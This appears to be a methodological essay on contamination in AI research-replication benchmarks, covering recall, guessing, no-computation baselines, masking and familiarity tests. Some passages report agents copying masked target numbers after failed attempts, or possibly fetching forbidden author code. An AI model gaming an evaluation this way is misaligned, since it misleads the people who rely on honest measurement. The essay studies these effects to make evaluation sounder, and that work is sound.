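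The difference matters more now that scores are high. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI model team, published PaperBench scores for five models. It used Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code items and never runs the agent's program. The comparable 2025 score is therefore o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev, not the 21.0% reported for the full benchmark.

| Model | Score on PaperBench Code-Dev |
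| --- | --- |
| o1 (April 2025) | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

The 2025 and 2026 scores aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and a different agent setup from the one used for o1. A high score on Code-Dev is also weak evidence that the code would produce the paper's results. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's Code-Dev scores and its scores on the full benchmark. Agents still struggle to complete the whole process. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 replication tasks from 12 research areas. The best one earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, and validation was the weakest stage.

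Qwen's notes on PaperBench give the judge, the number of runs and the time limit, but don't mention the blacklist or any search of the logs. For another benchmark in the same release, in which agents build whole software repositories, Qwen reports that it disabled commands that tried to download or install the target repository. A reader can't tell from the notes whether the agents in the PaperBench runs could open the authors' code, or whether anyone checked.

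Still, downloads alone are unlikely to explain the rise from 43.4% to 93.0%. If Qwen3.8-Max were no better than o1 at writing the code itself, and scored 100% whenever it fetched the authors' code, it would have had to fetch that code in nearly nine out of ten runs to reach 93.0%. Assuming a score of 100% is also generous, because Starace and colleagues found that the authors' repositories were often incomplete or contained bugs, and don't expect those repositories to earn full marks.

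An agent has to choose to break the rule each time it downloads forbidden code, but a memorised repository is available in every run on that paper. Recall could therefore raise the average score a good deal without any agent breaking the rule. Repeating the runs would not remove this effect, since they all use the same weights. We cannot tell from these scores how much of the rise comes from recall and how much from better programming.

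### Whether the papers are still recent enough

PaperBench's only protection against recall is the age of its papers. Starace and colleagues judged this enough for the models of early 2025 but didn't test it. Subtracting 116 days from a model's release date, as *Reconstruction* does, gives a rough check. The result is 28 June 2024, a few weeks before the conference, for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 22 October 2024, and 23 August, a few weeks after the conference, for the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

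The true cutoffs may well be earlier, but some of the papers and their code may have been online before the conference. The judgement was reasonable for most of the papers but not certain for all of them. Recall was also a smaller concern in 2025 because the agents had so little success that it could explain.

The judgement no longer holds for the models of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 has two reported cutoffs, and even the earlier one, April 2025, is nine months after the conference. Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to that model, is unlikely to have an older cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July 2026, so the model's training data would have to be about two years old to exclude the papers. Qwen3.8-Max followed in August. All of these models have probably had the chance to train on the papers and the authors' code.

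Models may have trained on the benchmark too. OpenAI published PaperBench in April 2025, and the Inspect port downloads the papers, addenda and rubrics from a public Hugging Face page. The agent doesn't see the rubric during a run, but the model could have memorized parts of it, including items as specific as the 32 reward bins. An agent with a web browser could also look up the rubric. A blacklist of the authors' code and other replications might not include the page with the rubrics, so an evaluator should add it.

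The benchmark has stayed in use. In December 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex listed a version with ten papers among its tests of AI self-improvement. Using the same papers allows new models to be compared with old ones, but the comparison becomes less fair as newer models get more opportunity to memorise the answers.

Replacing the papers would restore the protection for a while, but each new paper would need its own rubric. Evaluators can keep rubrics and addenda useful for longer by keeping them private. Starace and colleagues hold back a further set of papers for OpenAI's own use, which keeps the grading material for those papers out of public training data. The papers themselves, and any code their authors have released, can still end up in that data.

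## Withholding the finding to test rediscovery

A rediscovery test gives the agent a research question but not the paper, and the evaluator compares the agent's conclusion with the published one. This is the strictest kind of replication test because the agent must decide what to measure as well as how to measure it. But an agent can also pass by recalling the finding, which often fits in one sentence and so takes much less memorization than the many lines of code in an implementation.

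### Turning a paper into a question

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues released FIRE-Bench, whose core set is 30 papers on how language models behave. They picked papers that use public data and models, need less than a day on modest hardware, and report a specific finding in a figure or table.

GPT-5 Pro first breaks each paper into a tree of research problems. The root is the paper's broadest question, the branches are the narrower questions its authors studied, and each leaf is one experiment with its data, method and result. For Late Pruning, the root might be "How should one train a model when some of the data is wrong?" One branch would be "When should one remove examples with a large error?" A leaf below it would compare removing them from the start with removing them from the second pass on.

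Wang and colleagues choose a leaf that corresponds to a main result and give the agent the question one level above it. If they gave it the leaf, the agent would only have to run an experiment someone else had designed. The root would often be too broad to grade, because an agent could give a sound answer that didn't address the published result.

The agent also gets a list of materials and limits. For a question about whether language models can correct their own mistakes, the list specifies two models, three data sets, the accuracy measure and a limit of 300 calls to each model. These details follow the original experiment, so the agent already knows part of the design.

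To mark the answer, GPT-5.2 splits both the agent's conclusion and the published result into single claims and looks for matches. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the published result. The second measure is the share of the published claims that the agent found. Its usual name is recall, but "coverage" avoids confusion with recall from training. The F1 score combines the two:

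F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If the published result contains three claims and the agent makes four, two of which match, precision is 50%, coverage is 67% and F1 is 57%.

### One question worked through

One of the 30 papers, *Lost in the Middle*, tests how well language models use long inputs. The agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in the input. The published answer is a U-shape, with accuracy highest when the relevant document comes first or last and lowest when it is in the middle.

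In one run, the agent gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. It tried 200 questions with that document in each of the 20 positions, for 4,000 prompts in total. Accuracy was 53.4% when the document was among the first five, 42.7% in the middle and 45.1% among the last five. The agent concluded that early placement helps, that the middle is worst, and that accuracy recovers slightly at the end, though it noted that the difference between the middle and the end was not statistically significant.

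This conclusion fits the agent's own numbers better than it fits the published U-shape. An agent that repeated a stored finding would probably have reported a strong recovery at the end. In another case, the agent missed the recovery altogether, and Wang and colleagues counted that as a missed claim.

### Scores and a small contamination test

| Agent | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
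| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

Most of these runs date from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The scores also vary a lot between attempts at the same question. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, as two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce.

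Wang and colleagues couldn't add a blacklist to the commercial agents, so they didn't block the original papers online. Instead, they inspected the transcripts and found no agent looking up the original paper.

To test for contamination, they compared papers from before and after the training cutoff for the two OpenHands agents. They first sorted the papers by difficulty, which removes one difference that can distort the comparison. The table gives the F1 scores, with the number of papers in brackets.

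| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Wang and colleagues see no consistent advantage for the older papers. If we weight each difficulty level by its number of papers, GPT-5 scores about seven points higher on the older papers than on the newer ones, and o4-mini scores the same on both. With so few papers, a real effect of that size would be hard to tell from chance.

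The dates for o4-mini also look wrong. Only two of the seven easy papers count as older than its cutoff of 1 June 2024, although five of them were online as preprints by then. Some papers in the "after" group may therefore have been in the training data, which would hide an effect of recall.

Wang and colleagues also argue that even an agent that had read the paper would have to write code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. But FIRE-Bench's scoring doesn't enforce this, because the judge compares only the text of the conclusion with the published result.

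The agents' wrong answers are better evidence against widespread recall. Among claims that didn't match the published result, the share that contradicted it ranged from 42% (OpenHands with o4-mini) to 71% (Codex). An agent repeating a memorized finding would rarely report the opposite.

One of these questions is whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The published answer is yes. In one run, the agent removed all signs of race from 100 patient descriptions, added one racial label at a time and compared the predictions. It found no significant difference, though only 36% of GPT-3.5's responses were usable. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures on this question to agents leaving racial cues in the text, but this agent reported removing them. Its conclusion still counts as wrong under the scoring, and it would have scored higher if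 it had ignored its data and repeated the published finding.

### Requiring evidence for each finding

Du and Chung set three rediscovery tasks that required evidence for every claim, in the same October 2026 study as the two open questions described earlier. In their system, Station, six agents built on Gemini, GPT and Claude models worked without web access, running experiments and reading each other's write-ups. Another agent then combined their work into a report of about 8,000 words.

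One task concerns a neural network that has learned to play a box-pushing puzzle game. The agents get the trained network and the game, and have to find out whether the network forms internal plans and how these guide its moves. Before the first run, Du and Chung divided the original paper's findings into 11 items:

- Four concern whether one can read future moves from the network's internal state, and how.
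- Four concern how a plan develops. One of them is that the network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets.
- Three concern changing the plan from outside. For one of these, the agents must use puzzles with a short and a long solution, and steer the network from the short one to the long one.

The judge, GPT-5.5, credits an item only if the report states the finding and presents experimental evidence for it. The judge must also quote the relevant passage. An author of the original paper marked six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 items.

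| Share of findings recovered | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning in the puzzle game | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Simple structure in language model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory for time in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |

In the puzzle game, Station recovered nearly all the items about reading the plan, but only about 60% of those about how plans develop or how to change them. The agents never found that the network plans in both directions.

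Du and Chung acknowledge that their models may have seen the original papers. The models' training cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026, and the puzzle-game paper came out in April 2025. All three papers appeared at ICLR, which posts submissions online about half a year before the conference, so the models could have seen them earlier than the publication dates suggest. Du and Chung also asked the models for the findings directly and report that this failed to recover most of them, but they give no numbers.

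The comparison with other systems is more informative. Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2 used models from the same three families as Station and had at least as much time for experiments, yet they recovered far less. When Du and Chung removed two features of Station that keep agents working on one line of research, its score on the puzzle game fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The models had the same stored knowledge in both versions, so recall alone can't account for the higher score. Recall may still have helped, since an agent that half-remembers a finding has a reason to persist with the experiments that lead to it.

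Requiring evidence also limits what an agent can gain from a hint in the question. The question in the second task is whether language model outputs have a "low-rank" structure, meaning that a few basic patterns account for most of the variation, and whether this structure can support prediction or generation. Every system recovered at least 86% of the items about whether the structure exists. The question also contains a hint that the structure is useful for prediction, but the comparison systems recovered at most 6% of the items about that use. To get credit for those items, an agent had to build a working prediction from the structure and test it.

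### An agent whose model knew the answer

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues showed that agreement with a published finding can be misleading. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in each of six published circuits, and it had to work out what each component does. A circuit is a set of components inside a language model that together carry out a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

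For each component, the agent proposed several explanations and chose experiments to test them. For example, it could replace a head's output with that head's output on a different sentence and see whether the model's prediction changed. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's description to one of the published roles.

Haklay and colleagues compared this agent with a version in which Claude ran no experiments of its own. It received the outputs of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanation in one pass, so it couldn't follow up on anything unexpected. This version scored about as well as the full agent, so a good score on this test is poor evidence that an agent can plan research. The comparison doesn't show that the data were unnecessary, since both versions saw experimental data.

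The best-known of the six circuits is the one described earlier, which carries out indirect object identification in the small version of GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John visiting a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In the published explanation, 18 attention heads fall into six groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

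Haklay and colleagues tested Claude's memory of this explanation by giving it only the name of the circuit and one example sentence, with no web access. In the response they published, Claude placed 16 of the 18 heads in the correct groups, omitted the two heads that work against the right answer, and added two wrong heads to one group. Claude could not have produced that list by guessing, because this version of GPT-2 has 144 heads with arbitrary numbers.

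GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the explanation. This is a separate problem, because a judge that can recall the published answer may interpret a vague description as matching it.

The memorization test named the circuit, which may have made the answer easier to retrieve than it was during the task. To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments instead, Haklay and colleagues mixed each real result with a randomly scrambled copy:

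result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real result, and at α = 1 it sees only noise. Accuracy hardly changed up to about α = 0.7 and then fell sharply, both for the agent and for the version that ran no experiments of its own, so memory alone doesn't explain the scores.

The stable accuracy at lower noise is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 87% of its attention on "Mary". At α = 0.7, "Mary" still gets about 26%, while 61% goes to a random word. If the random word differs between sentences, the agent can find the real pattern by comparing several sentences. It could also recall the finding from memory. Haklay and colleagues point out that their results fit both explanations.

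### Guessing the finding from the question

A model can also produce the right finding without having memorised it. Another of the six circuits tracks which object is in which box, as in "The apple is in Box F ... Box F contains the". Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit several times, and each time it replied that it didn't recognise it. Its outline of how such a circuit would have to work still broadly matched the published finding. It described linking each object to its box, finding the box named at the end and copying the object from there.

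Claude's outline lacked the details that would indicate recall. It named no specific heads and suggested that similar circuits retrieve the answer in layers 8 to 11, but in the published circuit, the heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29.

Unlike recall, an informed guess draws only on general knowledge and the wording of the question. Using a paper from after the training cutoff therefore prevents recall, but the model can still guess the finding.

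Two questions in FIRE-Bench probably hint at the finding they ask agents to rediscover. One asks whether adding more model-written detail to simulated people "systematically" makes simulated populations less accurate, and the wording suggests that it does. The paper behind this question appeared after GPT-5's training cutoff, but the two agents built on GPT-5 scored 73.3 and 88.6 on the question. The other asks what makes a language model's errors "snowball", which implies that they do. These two questions have the highest average scores across the four agents of all 30 questions.

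Wang and colleagues instead attribute the high scores on these questions to the experiments being straightforward. The scores are consistent with both explanations. An evaluator could get a no-computation baseline by asking a model the same questions without letting it run anything. If that model's training ended before the paper appeared, a correct answer must be a guess.

A correct answer is weaker evidence that an agent investigated when the finding is easy to guess. Suppose an agent that investigates properly reaches the published finding 90% of the time, and an agent that only guesses reaches it 60% of the time. A correct answer is then 1.5 times as likely to come from the first agent as from the second. An evaluator who initially thought the agent was equally likely to have investigated or guessed should be 60% confident that it investigated. If guessing succeeds only 5% of the time,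 the ratio is 18 and the confidence rises to 95%.

Late Pruning's finding that removing examples with a large error helps is easy to guess, but its finding that removing them from the start lowers accuracy is harder. An evaluator could therefore mark the two separately and give more weight to the second. The wording of the question also matters, because "How does the timing of removal affect accuracy?" reveals less of the answer than "Why does removing examples too early hurt?"

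### Evidence from the research process

Stronger evidence comes from experiments whose outcome could have changed the agent's conclusion. While studying a name mover head, Haklay and colleagues' agent tested whether the head responds only to people or to anything that can receive something. It wrote new sentences about companies and other non-human things, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description doesn't contain that restriction, so the agent can't have taken it from there. But the judge only matched descriptions to published roles, so the extra finding didn't raise the agent's score.

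An evaluator can also change the experiment so that the published finding no longer holds. For Late Pruning, the evaluator might correct all the wrong answers in the quiz data, then check that late removal no longer improves accuracy before testing the agent. An agent that reports no improvement has followed its data, while one that still reports an improvement has relied on recall or a guess, or has misread its results. This is more informative than adding noise because the agent can still reach a correct conclusion, one that differs from the published finding.

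Another option is to grade the agent's evidence, whether or not its conclusion agrees with the source paper. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) does this for 40 tasks based on published studies in ten scientific fields. The agent gets the data and a neutral research goal, and can earn points for a well-supported negative result or counterexample. Four agents built on the same model earned about 35 of 45 points for producing evidence that others could trace. But they earned only about 2 of 15 for testing other explanations with controls, at most 2 of 15 for checking that the result holds when the analysis changes, and almost none of the 10 for confirming it on other data.

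Those checks would distinguish a tested conclusion from a guess, so the agents' reports on this benchmark gave little basis for telling the two apart. Marking evidence doesn't rule out recall either, because the benchmark's creators hide the source studies during the test but don't claim that the model never saw them in training.

An evaluator can also require a conclusion that makes testable predictions. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to explain puzzling observations in fields such as neuroscience and plasma physics. The agent submits its explanation in words and as a program, and the evaluators run the program on measurements the agent hasn't seen. Two judge models, which can run further experiments, then check which scientific insights follow from the explanation.

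| | Predictive accuracy | Scientific insights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists' published solutions | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Current agents predict nearly as well as the human solutions, but their explanations support fewer insights. The insight comparison favours the humans because its questions draw partly on insights from human scientists' recent work on the same problems. Geng and colleagues blocked access to the source papers but can't rule out that the models were trained on them. A recalled insight counts only if it follows from the agent's explanation, but the agent could have recalled the explanation too.

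### Human researchers guess too

A natural reply is that informed guessing is a normal part of research. Scientists usually pick the explanation that their experience suggests is most likely, then design an experiment to test it. An agent that guesses well needs fewer experiments, which matters if the aim is to predict how much AI could speed up research. By this argument, an evaluator who penalises agents for good guesses holds them to a standard that no human scientist meets.

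A guess doesn't disqualify an agent, but the guess should meet the standard set for human researchers, who have to show that theirs survived a test that could have refuted it. An evaluator can apply this standard by giving credit for the test and not for agreement with the paper alone.

The comparison with humans also depends on when the model's training ended. The original researchers had only earlier work to guess from. A model trained two years later may have read tutorials that recommend late removal as standard practice without mentioning Late Pruning. It could then guess correctly without recalling the paper, but it would be using knowledge the paper helped to create, so its success would be weak evidence that it could have made the discovery at the time. A model whose training ended before the paper appeared doesn't have this advantage, so comparing its guesses with those of the original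 researchers is fairer.

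## Asking for the result before any experiment is run

Choosing new papers makes recall less likely, but it doesn't measure how much a model can recall. The quickest direct test is to take away the model's tools, ask it for the paper's results and count how many it gets right. That score is the no-computation baseline. The test takes a few questions per paper instead of hours of GPU time, so an evaluator can run it on every candidate paper and drop those whose results the model can already output.

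### How to run the test

For Late Pruning, the question might be "What accuracy does 'Late Pruning' report on new questions, with and without its method? Answer to one decimal place, even if you are unsure." The evaluator should ask the same version of the model that will power the agent, in a separate session without web access. If the agent answered in its own session, it would have a number to aim for during the run.

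The evaluator has to decide how much of the paper to include in the prompt. A model given only the title has to answer from memory or guess, while one given the full text without the results may also infer the number from the rest of the paper. Including the text shows how much of the benchmark score an agent could get without running any experiments, but it makes the test a less pure measure of recall.

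The evaluator also has to decide whether the model may answer "unknown". If it may, a cautious model will give that answer even when it partly recalls the number. If it must always give a number, it will sometimes guess right, and the evaluator has to adjust for that.

The evaluator should ask each question several times, because a model's answers are partly random. If a model produces the 74.8% in one attempt out of five, asking once misses this memory 80% of the time, while asking ten times misses it only 11% of the time. The evaluator should also report the results paper by paper, because an average of 8% could mean that the model always gives the correct result for about one paper in twelve, or that it occasionally does so for any paper.

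The evaluator can estimate the rate of lucky guesses by asking the same questions about similar papers published after the training cutoff, where a correct answer can't be a memory. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a study of agents that propose research ideas, ran a similar check by giving five models the titles of ten such papers. No model could identify or describe any of them. Ten papers are too few to show that lucky guesses are rare, since a model with a 25% chance of guessing right on each paper would still miss all ten about 6% of the time.

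A correct exact number is stronger evidence of recall than a correct comparison. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can forecast which of two research ideas will work better, without running either. A model that correctly says late pruning beats early pruning may have made a good forecast, but it is much less likely to forecast an exact figure such as 74.8%.

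### How a loose tolerance inflates apparent recall

Suppose an evaluator asks about 100 papers just like Late Pruning. The model has memorized the results of five. For the other 95, it has only the accuracy without the method (71.2%) and the range of gains from methods of this kind (0 to 6 points), so it outputs a random number between 71.2% and 77.2%.

| Answers counted as correct | Chance that a guess is correct | Total share correct |
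| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 0.1 points of 74.8% | 3% | 8% |
| Within 1 point | 33% | 37% |
| Within 5% of the value (71.1% to 78.5%) | 100% | 100% |

The model remembers the same five results in every row. In the last row, it would pass even if it answered 71.2% every time, which would mean the method has no effect. Kim and colleagues used a 5% tolerance to grade AutoExperiment runs, where some tolerance makes sense because results vary randomly. A remembered number needs no tolerance, because the model has either stored the printed digits or it hasn't.

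If the evaluator knows the guessing rate, a simple formula removes its effect on average:

share recalled = (share correct − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

With the unrounded figures from the second row, this gives (36.7 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 5%. But with 100 papers, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish five remembered results from none. Setting a tight tolerance is better than correcting for guesses afterwards. Asking for the gain (3.6 points) or for several numbers at once also makes guessing harder.

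The right tolerance depends on the purpose. To detect recall, the evaluator should require the exact digits printed in the paper. To measure how much of a benchmark's score an agent can get without running experiments, the evaluator should use the benchmark's own tolerance, however loose, because the agent's answers will be graded with it.

### A baseline for astrophysics papers

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, used the test on 20 astrophysics papers, split into 111 tasks with help from the papers' authors. The agent gets the data and the paper and has to write the analysis itself. One of the easiest tasks is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. The authors also set the tolerance for each answer. If a task asks for several values, all must be right.

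For the baseline, Ye and colleagues removed the models' tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. They drew ten samples per paper, with and without letting the models reason first. Reasoning first changed the rates by at most 1.3 points. The table shows the rates with reasoning next to the scores from full runs.

| Model | No tools | Full run, numbers masked | Full run, numbers visible |
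| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 19% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 22% | 19% |
| o3 | 8.3% | 16% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 14% | 23% |

Ye and colleagues conclude from these rates, all under 9%, that leakage is not a concern in their setup. That seems right for GPT-5, whose full score is ten times its baseline. It is less clear for o4-mini, which scored 8% without tools and only 14% with them. This doesn't mean that over half of its score came from memory, because the full run's instructions told agents to submit nothing rather than guess, and the tasks o4-mini guessed correctly may not be the ones it solved with tools. An evaluator could settle this by comparing the two runs task by task and recalculating the score after removing the tasks the model can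 answer without tools.

### Masking the numbers

The baseline would have been meaningless if the models could have read the answers in the paper. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues had a language model copy out each paper in paragraph-sized pieces and replace the target values with a marker. They then had a model search the masked text for anything that still revealed an answer, and they removed the figures. The whole process cost less than $5 per paper. The search is needed because an agent can sometimes work out a masked number from the remaining text. If an evaluator masked the 74.8% in Late Pruning but left a sentence about "a gain of 3.6 points over 71.2%", the agent could recover the answer by adding the two numbers.

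Ye and colleagues also ran the agents once with the numbers left in, although the instructions still forbade copying them. They report that some agents gained 15 to 20 points or more, but in their published scores only Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained that much, going from 19% to 46%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gained seven to nine points, and the other three models scored slightly lower, within the usual variation between runs. Agents often copied the numbers after several failed attempts at the task.

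The four models that gained from visible numbers also had the four highest baselines. Perhaps the baseline partly reflects how readily a model gives a specific number without evidence, though with only seven models this could be a coincidence.

Alizadeh and colleagues found similar copying on ten tasks that were impossible because the necessary data were missing, so the correct answer was "No Data". Claude Code and Codex both got all ten right when they had only the code and the remaining data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they took numbers from the text. Evaluators can also use such tasks to look for recall, since an agent that reports the published number without having the paper must have remembered or guessed it. Neither agent did so here, though the task wording included a reminder that "No Data" was a possible answer.

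### Asking for an effect size

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. They compared results using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If two groups average 105 and 100 on a test and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.5.

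For the memory test, the model got the reference and the claim but not the data. It had to say whether it knew the paper, then give the direction of the effect, the test statistic, the sample size and its confidence from 1 to 10. The prompt told it to write "unknown" rather than guess. Holtdirk and colleagues would flag a study as possibly contaminated if the recalled d fell within 0.05 of the published value.

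The model said it knew 14 of the 180 papers, but none of its recalled values came within 0.05, or even 0.20, of the published effect. That is good evidence against widespread recall of exact results. Still, zero matches is surprisingly few, because many published effects are smaller than 1 and 14 plausible guesses would probably include a few within 0.20. The most likely explanation is that the model left some numbers blank, but Holtdirk and colleagues don't report how many it filled in. The prompt also has no field for d, so a model that remembered "about half a standard deviation" but not the test statistic would have had nowhere to enter it.

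In the reanalyses, the model's computed effect fell within 0.05 of the original in 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%, so the match rate depends heavily on the chosen tolerance.

### Asking which paper it is

Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to identify the papers rather than state the results. The agents worked with the same anonymized data and code from 54 social science papers. At the end of each run, the agent gave its best guess at the title, authors, journal and year, or "NA" if it didn't know.

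| Share of papers identified by Claude Code | |
| --- | --- |
| Title | 18.5% |
| Authors | 20.4% |
| Journal | 27.8% |
| Year | 48.1% |
| All four | 11.1% |

Codex did not get all four details right for any of the papers, and it answered "NA" to the questions about authors, journal and year 92.6% of the time. It still solved 62.1% of the tasks, so an agent can do much of this work without being able to name the paper.

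The results for single details need a correction for guessing. Of the 54 papers, 17 appeared in 2025, so an agent that always answered "2025" would be right 31% of the time. An agent could do better by using the dates in a data set. The journal is also easier to guess, because most of the papers come from a few leading general science journals. Titles and authors are much harder to guess, and Claude Code got them right for about one paper in five.

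Some of those identifications may not be recall either. The agent had instructions to search the files for identifying information before guessing, and the researchers had already found leftover clues such as author names in folder paths. An evaluator who wants to measure memory should ask the agent to cite the file behind each answer, as in this prompt, and count only the identifications for which it cites no file.

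Being able to name a paper is also different from knowing what it found. *EconCausal* (2025) tested whether 19 models could name the source of 68 questions about cause and effect in economics and finance. Closed models correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 22.7% of questions on average, and open models for 0.6%. Models that could name more sources did not consistently answer the questions better. A model that can't name a paper may still have stored its finding, as the study's discussion points out.

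### The same test on machine learning papers

All these rates come from other fields, and the astrophysics rates come from 2025 models. The same procedure works for machine learning, but the rates are probably different. Later machine learning papers often repeat a result in their comparison tables, so a model's training data may include the accuracy of a well-known method dozens of times. Many results are also percentages within a narrow range, which are easier to guess than a count of 864,268 stars.

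*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) used a related check. It studied whether models can come up with the ideas in future machine learning papers, so it first used titles to screen the candidate papers for memorization. The screening left 127 papers, all from March to September 2026.

Their study concerns a paper's ideas, not its exact results, so it doesn't show how often a model could state a number like the 74.8%. To check a doubtful training cutoff, an evaluator could also ask the model about the titles of papers from each month and see where recall drops. The true cutoff may be somewhat later than the drop, since the newest papers in the training data have had little time to be discussed elsewhere.

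A model's claim to know a paper doesn't show that it can recall what the paper contains. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, asked GPT-5.5 about papers submitted to ICLR. It said it recognised many of them, but the decisions it claimed to remember were no more accurate than chance after adjusting for its tendency to answer "accepted". It also couldn't reconstruct the abstracts from the titles. Counting its claims of recognition would have greatly overestimated what it could recall.

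### What a low rate can hide

Ye and colleagues caution that their baseline isn't a strict upper limit on contamination. One reason is that a model may have memorized the method but not the result. Suppose a model has learned from a tutorial that Late Pruning needs dropout switched off, but hasn't memorized the reported 74.8%. It would fail the test but still get the hardest part of the reimplementation right on the first attempt. For reimplementation, asking for the result tests the kind of memory that matters least, since the agent usually has the number anyway. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues include the result in the agent's instructions.

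Holtdirk and colleagues raise the same concern about their own test, since having seen a study could help a model write suitable analysis code even if it can't recall the effect. When they removed the methods section, the share of effects within 0.05 stayed at 24%, and with only the abstract it was 22%. They think the model relied mainly on the claim and the structure of the data. But the model could also have already learned the methods elsewhere, and asking for the effect size can't separate the two explanations.

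For reimplementation, it is better to ask about the code. The evaluator could ask how often Late Pruning's program re-ranks its examples and see whether the model answers 730. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes a related check where Claude Opus 4.6 had the papers and the released files but couldn't run anything. The model understood the papers well but often missed unstated settings and data-processing steps. Because it had the files, the check measured reading more than recall, but similar questions asked without the files would test memory.

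Another option is to show the model the start of a piece of code and ask it to continue. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports this test on changes to software repositories, using the first 40% of each change as the prompt. As a well-matched control, it uses other code from the same repositories, written before and after each model's cutoff. Three Claude models had memorized some of the repositories, but no model reproduced the benchmark's code more often than other code written before the cutoff in the same repositories. The models that had memorized many repositories didn't do measurably better on them, so a high rate of recall doesn't prove that recall raised the score.

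A model may also recognise a paper only after it starts work. The title is a weak cue if most of the training text referred to the method by a nickname. An unusual column name in the data might then lead the model to recall the whole analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues' test could catch this because it came at the end of the run. An evaluator can ask both before and after the run, and search the transcript for leftover clues if the model names the paper only afterwards.

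Finally, the model may decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did not claim to know 166 of Holtdirk and colleagues' 180 papers, and Codex left most of its fields at "NA". These non-answers could mean that the model had stored nothing, that it was unsure, or that it strictly followed the instruction not to guess. Requiring an answer removes some of this ambiguity. Measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to a paper's text avoid the problem because they don't depend on whether the model answers.

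## Measuring familiarity and comparing it with the score

An evaluator can look for stored text without asking the model questions. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities than similar text it hasn't seen. If recall raises an agent's scores, the agent should do better on tasks whose published solutions get high probabilities from its model.

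Chan and colleagues ran this test on MLE-bench in 2024. They also rewrote the task descriptions to make the tasks harder to recognise. Neither experiment showed an effect of recall, but both were too small to rule out a moderate one, and the agent they tested was much weaker than today's agents.

### Competitions, medals and scores

To build MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, removed those in Kaggle's loosely vetted "community" category, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, avoiding data sets widely used outside Kaggle. Each task consists of a description, the data, a grading program and a copy of the human leaderboard. They estimate that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to 22 of the tasks in under two hours, not counting training time, and that another 15 would take more than ten hours.

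Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, so the answers to the new test were already online.

An agent wins a medal if its score would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. The threshold depends on how many teams took part.

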